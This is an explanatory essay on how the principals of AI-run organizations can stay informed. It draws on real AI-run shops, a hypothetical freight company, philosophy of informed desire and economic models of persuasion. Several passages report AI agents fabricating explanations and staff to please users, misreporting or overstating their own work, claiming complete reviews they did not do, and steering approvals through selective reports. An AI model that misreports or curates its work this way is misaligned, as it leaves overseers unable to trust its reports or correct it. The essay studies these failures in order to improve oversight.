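# Stipulated full information and real procedures for informing the principals of AI-run organizations

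## AI-run organizations and two meanings of an informed principal

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI systems make most operating decisions and write most internal reports. In an AI-run firm, for example, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card) choose suppliers, set prices and report on the results. A warehouse whose robots follow a human manager's plan is not AI-run, and neither is a company whose managers use a chatbot to edit their memos.

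A principal, a term from law and economics, is a person or body on whose behalf the organization acts and who has the right to direct it, such as an owner, a board or a minister. That right distinguishes a principal from someone who merely gets their way. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that the AI developer had an AI agent run in its offices. When staff were voting on a name for the shop's AI manager, one of them claimed, without evidence, to bring the votes of a whole department. The shopkeeping agent then announced that a human employee had been elected chief executive. He held the title for a while, but he was never a principal because he had no right to direct the shop. The people overseeing the experiment had to take control back.

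The danger for principals is drift, a growing gap between what the organization does and what its principals direct or would endorse. A Stockholm café is a small example. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that sets up businesses for AI agents to run, opened the café in April 2026 with an agent named Mona as manager. According to the Vietnamese news site Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), Mona noticed over the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries and stopped ordering nearly all fresh food. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista described lunchtime customers who asked for food, found none and left. Most owners would accept cutting waste, but very few would have endorsed the result a few months later, a café with almost nothing to eat.

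The words "direct or would endorse" cover two kinds of failure. An organization may disobey an instruction, or it may obey every instruction and still arrive at something its principals would reject if they understood it. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, explains how the second kind happens. A person who gives an agent a goal also gives it discretion over how to pursue that goal. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong. Passi and Singh call the result the goal-plan-execution gap. Drift is this kind of gap in a whole organization, and it widens over time.

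### How far real organizations had come by late 2026

The nearest published cases are small shops, and none fully meets the definition. By August 2025, Andon Labs had placed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents made all the business decisions, including what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. Total sales had passed $14,000. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) nonetheless describes the agents as "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

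Anthropic's shop, a joint project with Andon Labs, improved during the second half of 2025 and began to make money. It also gained an AI chief executive, which approved the shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. But Anthropic continued to bar the shopkeeper from making payments so that a human would check every purchase, and the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

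Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, went further. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), Andon Labs rented the premises for three years and put an agent named Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and internet access. Luna's one instruction was to start a shop that made money. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compared its role to a chief executive's. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, claimed in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that agents were now running real businesses without a single human decision-maker.

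The store's first dismissal fits that claim poorly, because humans prompted the decision, checked it and carried it out. A worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and had since lost track of it, so it issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual step. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Stan reported that Luna recommended parting ways only after this request. People at the lab, which was also the worker's legal employer, then reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker.

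The shops have done badly commercially. Soon after the San Francisco store opened, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The store had made no profit by August, and a reporter who visited in September found no customers, according to the article shared in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The Stockholm café took in a little over $5,700 in its first weeks, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that the fees for running the AI model matched or exceeded its revenue on many days.

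The shops are also small enough for people to see what goes wrong. Willison (2026), a software developer, reposted Andon Labs' own account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. The baristas told Mona they could not cook the eggs, and later put its stranger purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". Andon Labs staff could still read almost every exchange between the vending machine agents and customers, but could no longer keep up with the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to one another.

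Large companies have the opposite problem. Oreskovic (2026), in *How to run a company*, reported from a conference on firms whose AI agents "vastly outnumber the humans", though that phrase comes from the headline and the article gives no count. Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, spoke there about agents that deal directly with other agents and said, "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops." Human executives still run these firms, but others want AI to run the company itself. The startup Skyfall AI plans to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and gradually reduce human involvement in it, according to Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. As of July 2026, this was still a plan and had no results.

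These are all partial cases. In the shops, AI agents make most of the decisions, but people are close enough to check their work and often do. In the large companies, there is too much work for people to review, but AI does not run the firm. The difficulty that most concerns principals arises when AI runs an organization and its work exceeds what people can review. An invented example illustrates this combination better than any real one.

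### The freight company

Suppose AI agents run a freight company for three human owners. The agents book loads, route trucks, schedule drivers and keep the accounts. The owners want a steady income and no unsafe trucks on the road. One day the agents propose replacing the contractor that maintains the fleet. The agents write a two-page report for the owners, who must approve or reject the proposal.

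Suppose also that the decision involves 200 material facts, meaning facts that could change the principal's verdict, alone or in combination. These include the new contractor's price, the distance from its workshop to the depot, the breakdown record of the fleets it already services, and the penalty for leaving the present contract early. Another might be that the present contractor's mechanics have refused several times to release trucks that the dispatching agents wanted back on the road. Two pages have room for perhaps a dozen such facts.

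Whether a fact is material depends on what the principal cares about, not on whether anybody reports it. Owners who cared only about money would be interested in the mechanics' refusals only as a cost. The agents may have logged the refusals in good faith as scheduling delays and never thought them worth mentioning. The owners cannot tell from the two pages they read that the refusals happened, or that some 188 other facts exist.

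Human boards also rely on short reports. Henderson and Smith's *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* advises directors to ask management for a "board-appropriate summary" of how the company uses AI, and it treats the gap in information between boards and managers as a standing problem. Unlike such a board, the freight owners have no human manager who has watched the work on their behalf. They also differ from Andon Labs, which raised the matter of the late worker itself and so knew something was wrong before Luna recommended anything. The freight owners learn from the agents' proposal that there is a question about maintenance.

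### Two sentences that sound alike

Suppose the owners approve. Somebody later asks whether the change of contractor really had their backing, and gets one of two answers:

1. The owners would approve if they knew everything.
2. The owners were informed and approved.

The first is a conditional about what the owners would say if they were told all 200 facts. It can be true even though nobody will ever tell them all 200, and even if they have never seen the proposal. The second is about an actual event, in which three people read a particular document on a particular day and approved it. There may be minutes to prove it.

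Let V be the owners' values, that is, their aims and priorities, and let F be the full set of relevant facts. Let R be the reporting rule by which the agents turn facts into what the owners see, so that R(F) is the two-page report. Let E(v, i) be the verdict that a principal with values v reaches on information i. The first sentence is then a claim about E(V, F), and the second records E(V, R(F)). Of these two verdicts, only E(V, R(F)) is observable.

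Neither sentence implies the other. The owners may read the two pages, like the price and approve, although they would have kept the old contractor had they known why its mechanics held trucks back. Then the second sentence is true, in the everyday sense of "informed", and the first is false. Or the owners may distrust the projected savings and refuse, although the full facts would have shown them that the old contractor had been billing for work it never did. Then the first sentence is true, but the owners did not approve. The actual and fully informed decisions can also agree when the report leaves out nearly everything, as long as the missing facts would not have changed the decision. So a recorded approval or refusal does not by itself establish what the owners would have decided with full information.

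People easily slip from one sentence to the other because the difference is hard to see in small matters. Someone who has seen the price of a coffee and tasted it knows most of what could matter. With 200 facts and a two-page report, the difference can be decisive, and what the second sentence describes can become a formality. Passi and Singh describe such nominal oversight, in which an approval prompt gives the appearance of supervision and people stay formally accountable for outcomes after they have lost track of how the decisions were made. How far a report can sway the principal's approval depends on R, the reporting rule.

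The first sentence seems to be the better test of whether an AI-run organization serves its principals, because it relies on their values and removes the effects of their ignorance. Philosophers have long studied such tests under the name "ideal-advisor theories", which judge an action by what a fully informed version of a person would endorse or advise.

### The circularity

Anyone who applies that test to the freight company needs to know what its agents have been doing. The agents keep the maintenance logs, correspond with both contractors and write the report. Using the test is therefore circular, because the organization being judged supplies the information used to judge it, even if its agents have drifted.

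Small real cases already show the difficulty of checking an AI's work through its own account. When readers of an online forum asked for logs that would separate human decisions at Andon Market from the AI's, Luna replied in a blog post, *On Running a Real Business*. Luna stated that most of the dozens of daily decisions "happen without human input" and gave a few examples, but no logs. That may well be accurate, but a reader who doubted Luna's autonomy has only Luna's description to go on. In the first phase of the office shop, Anthropic gave the agent tools for keeping its own notes on matters such as current balances and projected cash flow, because the model could not process the shop's full history at once. Another Andon Labs agent, which Lichtenberg and his colleagues at *Fortune* tried out before a conference, lost track of several orders and noted items as procured when they had not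 been. Anyone who checked on the orders by reading those notes would have wrongly concluded that the items had been procured.

Asking the agent directly does not reliably help. An employee of Andon Labs asked one agent how it was placing items in an online shopping cart. The agent described a script that did not exist, and when he challenged it, it gave the script a name and a list of inputs. Another agent, asked who made sure that prices were fair, invented a four-person pricing team and named its members. Andon Labs found that practically all the deception it saw was fabrication of this kind, meant to please a customer, and warned that deception is hard to tell from hallucination (the confident output of false statements) and from forgetfulness. The circularity can therefore arise even when an organization is not scheming but only eager to please or forgetful. The employee had reason to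 doubt the script because his company had set up the agent, but the three freight owners have no such background knowledge.

The circularity raises two questions. The first is whether "what the owners would approve if they knew everything" is still a standard at all once the knowledge has to come from the agents. If it is, the second is whether there is any practical way to apply it. The questions need to be taken in this order because even better audits would need a standard to check against. If the standard survives, the owners may still have no way to find out whether the new maintenance contract meets it.

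## How a standard can stipulate full information

The test of what the freight owners would approve if they knew everything fits on one line. Let *a* be an action that the organization takes or proposes, such as changing the maintenance contractor. Then:

*a* is within direction if and only if E(V, F) endorses *a*.

An organization drifts when more and more of its actions fail this test. "Endorses" has to mean "would accept" rather than "would prefer to everything else". If two garages are equally good, the agents do not drift by picking one of them.

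R, the agents' reporting rule, does not appear on that line. If the agents stretched their two pages to twenty, or left out the new contractor's price, the owners might vote differently. E(V, F) would stay the same, because the owners' values and the merits of both contractors would not have changed. The agents' reporting can also matter as one of the facts. Owners who knew that the agents had logged safety refusals as scheduling delays might reject the proposal for that reason alone, but they would then be judging the agents' reports rather than relying on them.

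A standard can stipulate full information by assuming it, just as a physics exercise can tell students to ignore friction without requiring anyone to build a frictionless slope. The test supposes that the owners know F and leaves out how they came to know it. The definition is therefore not circular, but circularity arises when somebody tries to find out what E(V, F) is and has to ask the agents.

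The line is short because its symbols leave several choices unstated. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, gives an equally short formula: values are exactly the things that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. Lewis then asks, among other things, what kind of attitude valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. The freight test needs similar answers about whose values count, which facts the imagined owners know, how much better than usual they reason, and whether they are choosing for themselves or advising their actual selves.

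### Whose values

In 1952 Roderick Firth explained moral claims by the reactions of an ideal observer, who is impartial, knows every non-ethical fact and can picture all of them vividly. This observer is not any particular person. The freight owners could learn from the observer's moral reactions whether the new contract was right, but not whether it served their own aims.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts from a particular person's desires and corrects them for ignorance. He uses this to describe what is good for that person, which he distinguishes from what is morally good, and he accepts that some people may have an interest in things that others find repulsive. The freight test has the same consequence. If the three owners cared only about money, a contract that put dangerous trucks on the road could be within direction. The test measures only whether an organization is faithful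 to its principals, so drivers, regulators and other road users may have serious complaints about an organization that passes.

V stands for the owners' starting values. Railton points out that giving people the information and mental powers to correct their desires may disturb the psychology under study. An owner who spent a month reading maintenance logs might come out caring less about income and more about mechanics. Her new opinion of the contract would then reflect both what she had learned and how her values had changed. Holding V fixed isolates the effect of the knowledge, but it doesn't help if the agents had already shaped her values before anyone wrote them down.

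The company also has three owners, who may disagree. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, faces the same problem with all living people as its principals. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an extremely advanced AI would do what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would act only where most people's wishes under those conditions agreed. If nearly everybody wanted protection from a murderous machine but people still differed over pizza toppings, the AI should provide the protection and not interfere with the toppings.

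A freight company has to service its trucks even when its three owners disagree, so it needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one. The voting rule in its founding documents is an obvious candidate. Arbital notes that Yudkowsky's proposal need not work like a majority vote, since a few people who care intensely may outweigh many who barely care. The owners might want a similar rule if one of them would be driving the trucks.

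### Which facts

People can accept or reject something because they don't know enough about it. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that the two are incompatible. He also imagines having no wish to eat pineapple when he would love the taste. Informed desires seem a better guide to what would benefit someone than the desires they happen to have.

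Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how quickly the information requirement grows for a theory that bases well-being on desire. The theory has to require knowledge of the thing desired, because someone may want a drug without knowing its long-term effects. It also has to require knowledge of the alternatives and the ability to understand all this. Even then, people can know facts about two films without knowing how each would affect them, so the theory ends up requiring experience of every life open to the person. Shemmer accepts an objection, raised by Connie Rosati among others, that nobody could be fully informed in that sense, because it would mean taking up conflicting points of view at the same time.

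The freight test needs far less information because it applies to a maintenance contract rather than a whole life. For this proposal, F consists of the 200 material facts, including facts about alternatives such as keeping the old contractor on new terms. The owners could read them all in an afternoon if someone they had reason to trust wrote them down.

Yudkowsky's phrase "everything the AI knew" would be too weak a standard for the freight company. Arbital illustrates extrapolation with a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has none. The helper brings lemonade, guessing that the friend would want it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. This works if the helper has looked properly, but if the helper has missed a carton behind the milk, a friend who knew everything the helper knew would still choose lemonade, wrongly believing there was no juice.

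The freight agents are not superintelligent, so they can miss facts that a superintelligent AI might notice. Suppose they filed the mechanics' refusals as delays and never recorded the reason. The reason belongs to F, but the agents don't know it, and neither would owners who knew exactly what the agents knew. F therefore has to mean the facts themselves, whether or not the organization has noticed them.

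### Better reasoning, and advice

Railton imagines a person, A, turning into A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and no faults in choosing means to his ends. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which travelers often cannot tell from how they feel, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead, even though he also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them.

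The standard looks to what A+ would want A to seek if A+ had to step into A's actual situation, not to what A+ wants for himself. The two can differ sharply, as Railton shows with the desire for knowledge. A+ has no wish to learn more, since he has nothing left to learn, but he may well want A to learn more.

An owner of the freight company who already knew everything would never pay for an inspection of the new contractor's workshop, because she would know what the inspector would find. But she might insist on one if she were advising her actual, ignorant self. If E(V, F) recorded what informed owners would choose for themselves, every audit and trial period would look like a waste of money and would count as drift. The verdict therefore has to be advice about what the organization should do for owners who know only what they actually know.

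However, being informed does not make someone a good adviser. Shemmer compares the informed self to a man who wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, for his own convenience rather than the neighbor's good. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would solve this but make the theory circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which the theory is meant to define. The freight test avoids this problem because it does not define well-being, so it can require the adviser to apply V.

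An adviser may also acquire new enthusiasms. Shemmer imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, which the facts permit but do not require, and then wants the actual self to convert too. He proposes that someone the actual self reasonably trusts must be able to see the justification for the advice. This limit would also rule out advice from an informed freight owner who had merely become enthusiastic about electric trucks.

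If a standard imagines owners who reason too much better than the real ones, the real owners may not recognize them as themselves. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's criticism of full-information theories, reports her argument that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. As Shemmer recounts the argument, a person told what her fully informed self wants for her might answer that this self is not really her. Rosati allowed that the informed self can still have authority if it addresses the concerns that led the person to seek a better view.

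Three owners with time to read, sound arithmetic and their usual interest in income and safe trucks would meet that condition and still be recognizably the same people. They would be harder to recognize if they also thought as fast as an AI and had weighed every possible argument, and a maintenance contract hardly requires such owners.

The more modest version should also have some influence on the real owners. Railton observes that when people doubt a desire and become convinced that they would not want to have it if they knew more, they usually feel this as a reason not to act on it, even if the desire remains. Owners who liked the new contractor's price would presumably hesitate if they learned that their informed selves would turn it down.

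### End conditions and processes

Firth, Lewis and Railton each describe a fit judge, or the right conditions for judging, but do not prescribe how to become such a judge or reach those conditions. In 1979, Richard Brandt described a process, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind, and the desires that survive count as rational.

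Coherent extrapolated volition mixes the two. Its end condition is that the person knows everything the AI knows. But Yudkowsky wants a question that a machine could compute, so Arbital also lists directions in which to extend a person's thinking, toward more knowledge, more arguments and more self-knowledge. Its advocates still consider it far too difficult to be the goal of anybody's first advanced AI.

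A process needs a supply of information. If the freight owners tried Brandt's exercise tomorrow, they would have to read the agents' logs. An end condition needs no supplier, so the agents' honesty doesn't affect it, but it also doesn't tell the owners what to do. Rosati remarked that theories of this kind may offer a standard of a person's good even if nobody can use it to make choices. Whether such a standard is worth having is a separate question. It is also uncertain whether the end condition has a definite result. Railton sketched two reasons to think that the fully informed A+ would have definite wants, but each depends on what he admitted was a big "if".

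An action can meet an end condition without anyone knowing that it does. Railton contrasts Lonnie with Tad, another dehydrated traveler, who wants clear fluids, drinks them and feels better. Tad may know how to treat dehydration, or he may just be lucky. Owners who approve a contract based on two pages may be in Tad's position or Lonnie's.

### Indicating, constituting and adopting

Suppose somebody learned that the fully informed owners would reject the new contractor. Their rejection might reveal that the contract was already bad for them, or it might be what makes the contract bad. The philosopher David Enoch illustrated this distinction in *Why Idealize?* (2005) with the example of a watch, which Sobel quotes. Charging the watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and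 nobody would have that reason to improve the watch. Enoch argued that the natural reason for idealizing a judge likewise applies only when the judge is tracking an independent truth.

On what may be called the indicating reading, the informed verdict is evidence of what is already so. Whether the new contractor keeps the trucks safe depends on its mechanics, tools and habits, not on the owners' opinion. More knowledge helps the owners see whether the trucks are safe, but other evidence may serve as well. If breakdowns double under the new contractor, the owners have learned something about the contract without working out what they would think if fully informed.

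Railton leans this way. In his view, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's wishes follow from those facts. He compares this to radioactive decay. An ideally informed person might put the probability of a certain rate of decay at one fifth because physics makes it one fifth, and the estimate has no effect on the uranium. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, also reads him as grounding value in natural facts independent of subjective opinions. Yet Sobel lists him among the philosophers who developed or endorsed accounts in which informed preferences determine what is good for someone. His theory can evidently be read either way, partly because the facts about Lonnie include facts about what Lonnie likes.

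The indicating reading has more trouble when the owners' two aims conflict. Suppose the new contractor is cheaper but very slightly less safe. How much risk is worth accepting for more income depends on the owners' priorities, which they may never have spelled out even to themselves. Facts about brakes and invoices can't settle it. On the constituting reading, the owners' informed verdict settles it, and there is no further fact that could make the verdict right or wrong.

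Enoch's challenge is hardest to meet here. If the owners' verdict is what counts, why not accept the one they gave when they approved the two pages? Answering that informed verdicts match our intuitions better is not enough, because Enoch thinks that many theories could be made to match them and that a theory needs some further reason in its favor.

Sobel replies that the purpose of information is to give people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the taster cleanse her palate between flavors and vary the order of the samples, without favoring a particular result. He adds that people who wanted to rig a test to confirm what they already believed would hardly choose one based on full information, since it is so hard to know what a highly idealized person would want.

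His reply fits the freight company case well. The owners approved the contractor from a two-page description, but the company will get the real contractor even where that description is wrong. Correcting the description leaves the decision with the owners and ensures that they are deciding about the real contract. The reply is less convincing as a defense of superhuman reasoning, which does more than correct a description.

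Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But he had already conceded in 2005 that his argument does not defeat revisionary theories, which propose a better way of thinking about value rather than claiming to capture what people already mean. A company can deliberately take this revisionary approach by stipulating full information in its standard.

On the adopted reading, the owners agree when they set up the company to measure drift from E(V, F), much as mapmakers agree on a sea level from which to measure heights. The owners need not believe that an informed verdict reveals or creates value. They need a baseline that suits its purpose, and they have a practical reason not to use their own recorded approvals. Drift would then be zero whenever the agents obtained a signature, whatever the agents had left out of the report.

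Arbital makes a related argument for coherent extrapolated volition, using two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants the other to program his own figure into an AI, and both would dislike a figure halfway between. They can still agree on a method for finding out, and they will agree more easily before the method has produced an answer. Similarly, at the start, a cautious freight owner and a profit-minded one may expect different verdicts about contractors and still accept the same test. Once they are considering a particular contract, whichever of them stands to lose has a motive to dispute the test. An agreement binds only the people who made it, so the truck drivers have no reason to treat the baseline as authoritative, and the owners can amend it later.

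The three readings differ when informed owners reason badly. Suppose the owners know all 200 facts, including an accurate figure for brake failures, and approve the contract because the figure looks small, though a careful calculation would have alarmed them. On the indicating reading, their verdict is a faulty measurement that better reasoning would improve. On the constituting reading, they have made no mistake about the contract unless the standard also stipulates better reasoning than theirs. On the adopted reading, the answer depends on what the owners agreed when they set up the company. They would be wise to decide then whether the test means their own judgment of a risk or their judgment with a statistician's help.

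## How the organization's reports shape what its principals approve

The real freight owners see a two-page report instead of all 200 facts, so their verdict on the maintenance contract depends on R, the agents' reporting rule. This rule, which may be unwritten, is the combined effect of what the agents log, how they label it, which entries they choose for the report, how they word the summary and how they answer when an owner writes back. Each of these can make E(V, R(F)) differ from E(V, F) even if the owners' values stay the same.

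To follow one fact along this path, suppose the mechanics refused nine times last year to release a truck, always because of worn brakes.

### What the agents record

If a mechanic holds back a truck because of its brakes and tells the dispatching agent why, but the agent logs only the new departure time, no later report can include the brake problem unless somebody asks the mechanic.

The record can also list work that nobody did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of what went wrong when they delegated work to agents, counted 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misreported its own actions. In one case, an agent had not updated one of 15 files, though it reported that it had. In another 213 cases (3.2%), the agent misdescribed the state of the system it was working in. The study collected failures, so these percentages do not show how often agents misreport in ordinary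 use. At the freight company, a log entry for a brake inspection that never happened would look the same to the owners as a true one.

Categories can hide a fact even when the log contains it. Suppose the dispatching agent does note the worn brakes, but the agent that compiles the monthly statistics has categories only for weather, traffic and scheduling, so it counts the nine refusals among 400 scheduling delays. That is defensible, since the trucks did leave late, but nobody can recover the refusals from the total.

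Let F₁ be the facts if mechanics held back nine unsafe trucks, and F₂ the facts if a muddled timetable caused all 400 delays. If R(F₁) = R(F₂), the owners read the same two pages in both cases and will reach the same verdict, however careful they are. If E(V, F₁) and E(V, F₂) differ, that verdict is wrong in at least one case.

A category can also change what the organization does. *When Everyone Can See Everything, Who Actually Understands Anything?*, a United Nations University essay by Tshilidzi Marwala, describes customer service staff who answer faster but give worse service because their employer measures response times. If the freight owners judge the agents by scheduling delays, a contractor that never holds back a truck will look like an improvement. The proposal to change contractors could have started this way, without any agent intending to weaken safety.

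### What reaches the two pages

There are roughly six quintillion ways to choose a dozen facts from 200, and each can produce a report with no false sentences. An agent that picks the facts with the largest effect on cost will omit the refusals because nine late trucks cost little, while an agent trying to get the contract approved will omit them because they count against approval. The owners may receive the same two pages from either agent.

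Economists treat this kind of selection separately from lying, although AI agents do both. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on the subject into models in which the informed party can withhold facts but not lie, and models of "cheap talk", in which the informed party can say anything without penalty and nobody can verify it.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog, a collection of mathematical proofs and the code of a billing service. Each set was small enough for the model to take in at once, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers compared the final report with a transcript of what the agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even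 one line unique to it. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or did not mention the gap (27.5%).

The models misled in different ways. In 54 of its 82 incomplete runs, Grok-4.6 did not mention the files it had missed, and in 8 others it claimed a complete review. Claude Opus 5 claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs, but it never just left the missed files unmentioned. Agents that falsely claimed to have covered everything missed the defects planted by the researchers at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

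The count of missed files comes directly from the transcripts, but an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided which reports were misleading. No human judges took part, so the experiment does not show how many readers would have believed the reports. It also does not show whether any agent meant to deceive, because the researchers checked only whether the agent had done the work it reported.

A summary can also overstate something true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified unfaithful claims by agents about their own programming work and found that 235 of them (69.3%) overstated success. In one case, the agent's work passed 225 tests and the agent reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong place. In 56 of the claims, an agent inferred a further result from an intermediate step or a limited check. The freight agents would do the same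 if they confirmed that the new contractor's certificates were valid and then wrote that its workshop was safe.

Several agents may contribute to a summary before it reaches the owners. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents to which it delegates work, without verifying them. If the dispatching agent wrote "delay" and the statistics agent counted a delay, the agent that writes the report can summarize both faithfully and still mislead the owners.

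### Who answers the owners' questions

An owner might notice the phrase "scheduling delays" and ask what caused them. The agents will look in the same log the report was based on and confirm that they were scheduling delays. Because the answer and the report come from the same entries, their agreement should hardly raise her confidence. She would not think to ask about refusals, because nothing in the report suggests there were any.

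The wording of her question also affects the answer, because AI models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. An owner who writes "I assume these were the usual problems?" makes it easy for the agents to say yes.

*Opacity, Sycophancy, and the AI Governance Gap* (Aradhyamath, 2026) argues that these weaknesses reinforce one another. Principals cannot see inside the model, the model is too agreeable to object to a bad instruction, and people tend to accept a machine's output without properly evaluating it (automation bias), which removes the last chance of catching the error. The paper concludes that together these weaknesses close every meaningful route for correcting mistakes. That seems too strong for the organizations that exist so far. The baristas in Stockholm could see without Mona's help that a café with no stove had no use for 120 eggs. The argument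 fits the freight owners better because they never see the trucks.

The owners could read the logs themselves instead of asking the agents. Marwala doubts that this would be enough, because a board member and a data scientist can draw very different insights from the same dashboard. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives his view some support. In its experiment, people who checked an agent's work using a detailed display of its steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that had a large effect. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. A better dashboard might likewise make owners more confident in a wrong judgment.

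### When the owners know the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that owners may be unable to correct for the agents' choice of what to report, even if they know exactly how the agents made it. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a case, and the judge knows why he chose that investigation. The example's numbers also work for the freight company.

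Suppose the agents make 100 proposals, of which fully informed owners would endorse 30. The owners know this proportion but not which proposals are good. A wrong approval is as bad for them as a wrong refusal, so they approve a proposal only if it has at least an even chance of being good. Without reports, they would refuse all 100.

The agents want every proposal approved. They may choose how to test the proposals, but they must report the result of the test honestly. A perfect test would get them 30 approvals. They do better with an easier test, one that all 30 good proposals pass and 3/7 of the bad ones pass too. For maintenance contractors, this might be a road test on dry, level ground. The agents recommend whatever passes:

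| | Owners would endorse if fully informed | Owners would reject if fully informed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not recommended | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

By Bayes's rule, the chance that a recommended proposal is good is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 1/2.

Half of the 60 recommended proposals are good, which is just enough for the owners to approve them all. If the owners were fully informed, they would withdraw half of those approvals. They know the agents' rule and hold no false beliefs, but they can't tell from the rule which of the recommended proposals are bad.

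The reports are also no use to the owners in this example. The owners decide 70 cases out of 100 correctly, by approving 30 good proposals and refusing 40 bad ones, but they would have been right just as often if they had refused everything unread. They also wouldn't discover the problem by re-examining the proposals they refused, because all those refusals were correct.

At exactly even odds, the owners have no reason to prefer approval to refusal, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that they then do what the agents want. Real agents could leave a small margin by recommending 29 bad proposals instead of 30. If they recommended 31, fewer than half of the recommended proposals would be good, and the owners would refuse them all.

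Stricter owners would fare better. If they approve a proposal only when its chance of being good is at least *p*, where *p* is above 0.3, the agents can get at most 30/*p* approvals out of 100. Owners who require a 75% chance would approve 40 proposals, of which 10 would be bad, and owners who require 90% would approve about 33. The freight owners could reasonably be this strict, since a truck with bad brakes is worse than a missed saving. But they can calculate the effect only if they know how many proposals are good and how easy the test is to pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows both, whereas the freight owners would get both figures from the agents.

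### When the agents want slightly more than the owners

Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender cannot misstate a result once it is in. The freight agents can write whatever they like. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed this harder case, and their model became the standard one for cheap talk. (Joel Sobel is an economist, not the philosopher who wrote about ice cream tests.)

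Suppose the owners must set next year's repair budget between $0 and $1 million. Only the agents know *t*, the best budget for the owners given the facts. Before the report, every figure in that range is equally likely to be *t*. The owners' loss is the square of the difference between the budget and *t*. The agents' loss works the same way, except that their ideal budget is $50,000 higher than *t*. If the budget range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this $50,000 bias, *b*, is 1/20.

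The owners would not believe an exact figure. If they did, agents who knew that $400,000 was best would report $450,000. Owners who expected this would subtract $50,000, which would give the agents a reason to add still more. The agents can credibly report only that the best amount lies in some broad range, and only if claiming the next higher range would lead the owners to approve more than even the agents want.

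With a bias of 1/20, there can be at most three such messages. The cut-offs are at 2/15 and 7/15 of the scale, so "low" means up to about $133,000, "middle" means from there to about $467,000, and "high" means anything above that. The owners respond with the midpoint of the reported range, which is about $67,000, $300,000 or $733,000. Agents who know that *t* is at the lower cut-off would like about $183,000, which is halfway between $67,000 and $300,000, so they are indifferent between "low" and "middle". If *t* is lower, they prefer "low", and if it is slightly higher, they prefer "middle".

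Applying the same condition at every cut-off makes each range wider than the one below it by 4*b*, here $200,000. If there are *N* ranges and they fill the whole scale, the lowest has the width

(1 − 2*b* *N*(*N* − 1)) / *N*.

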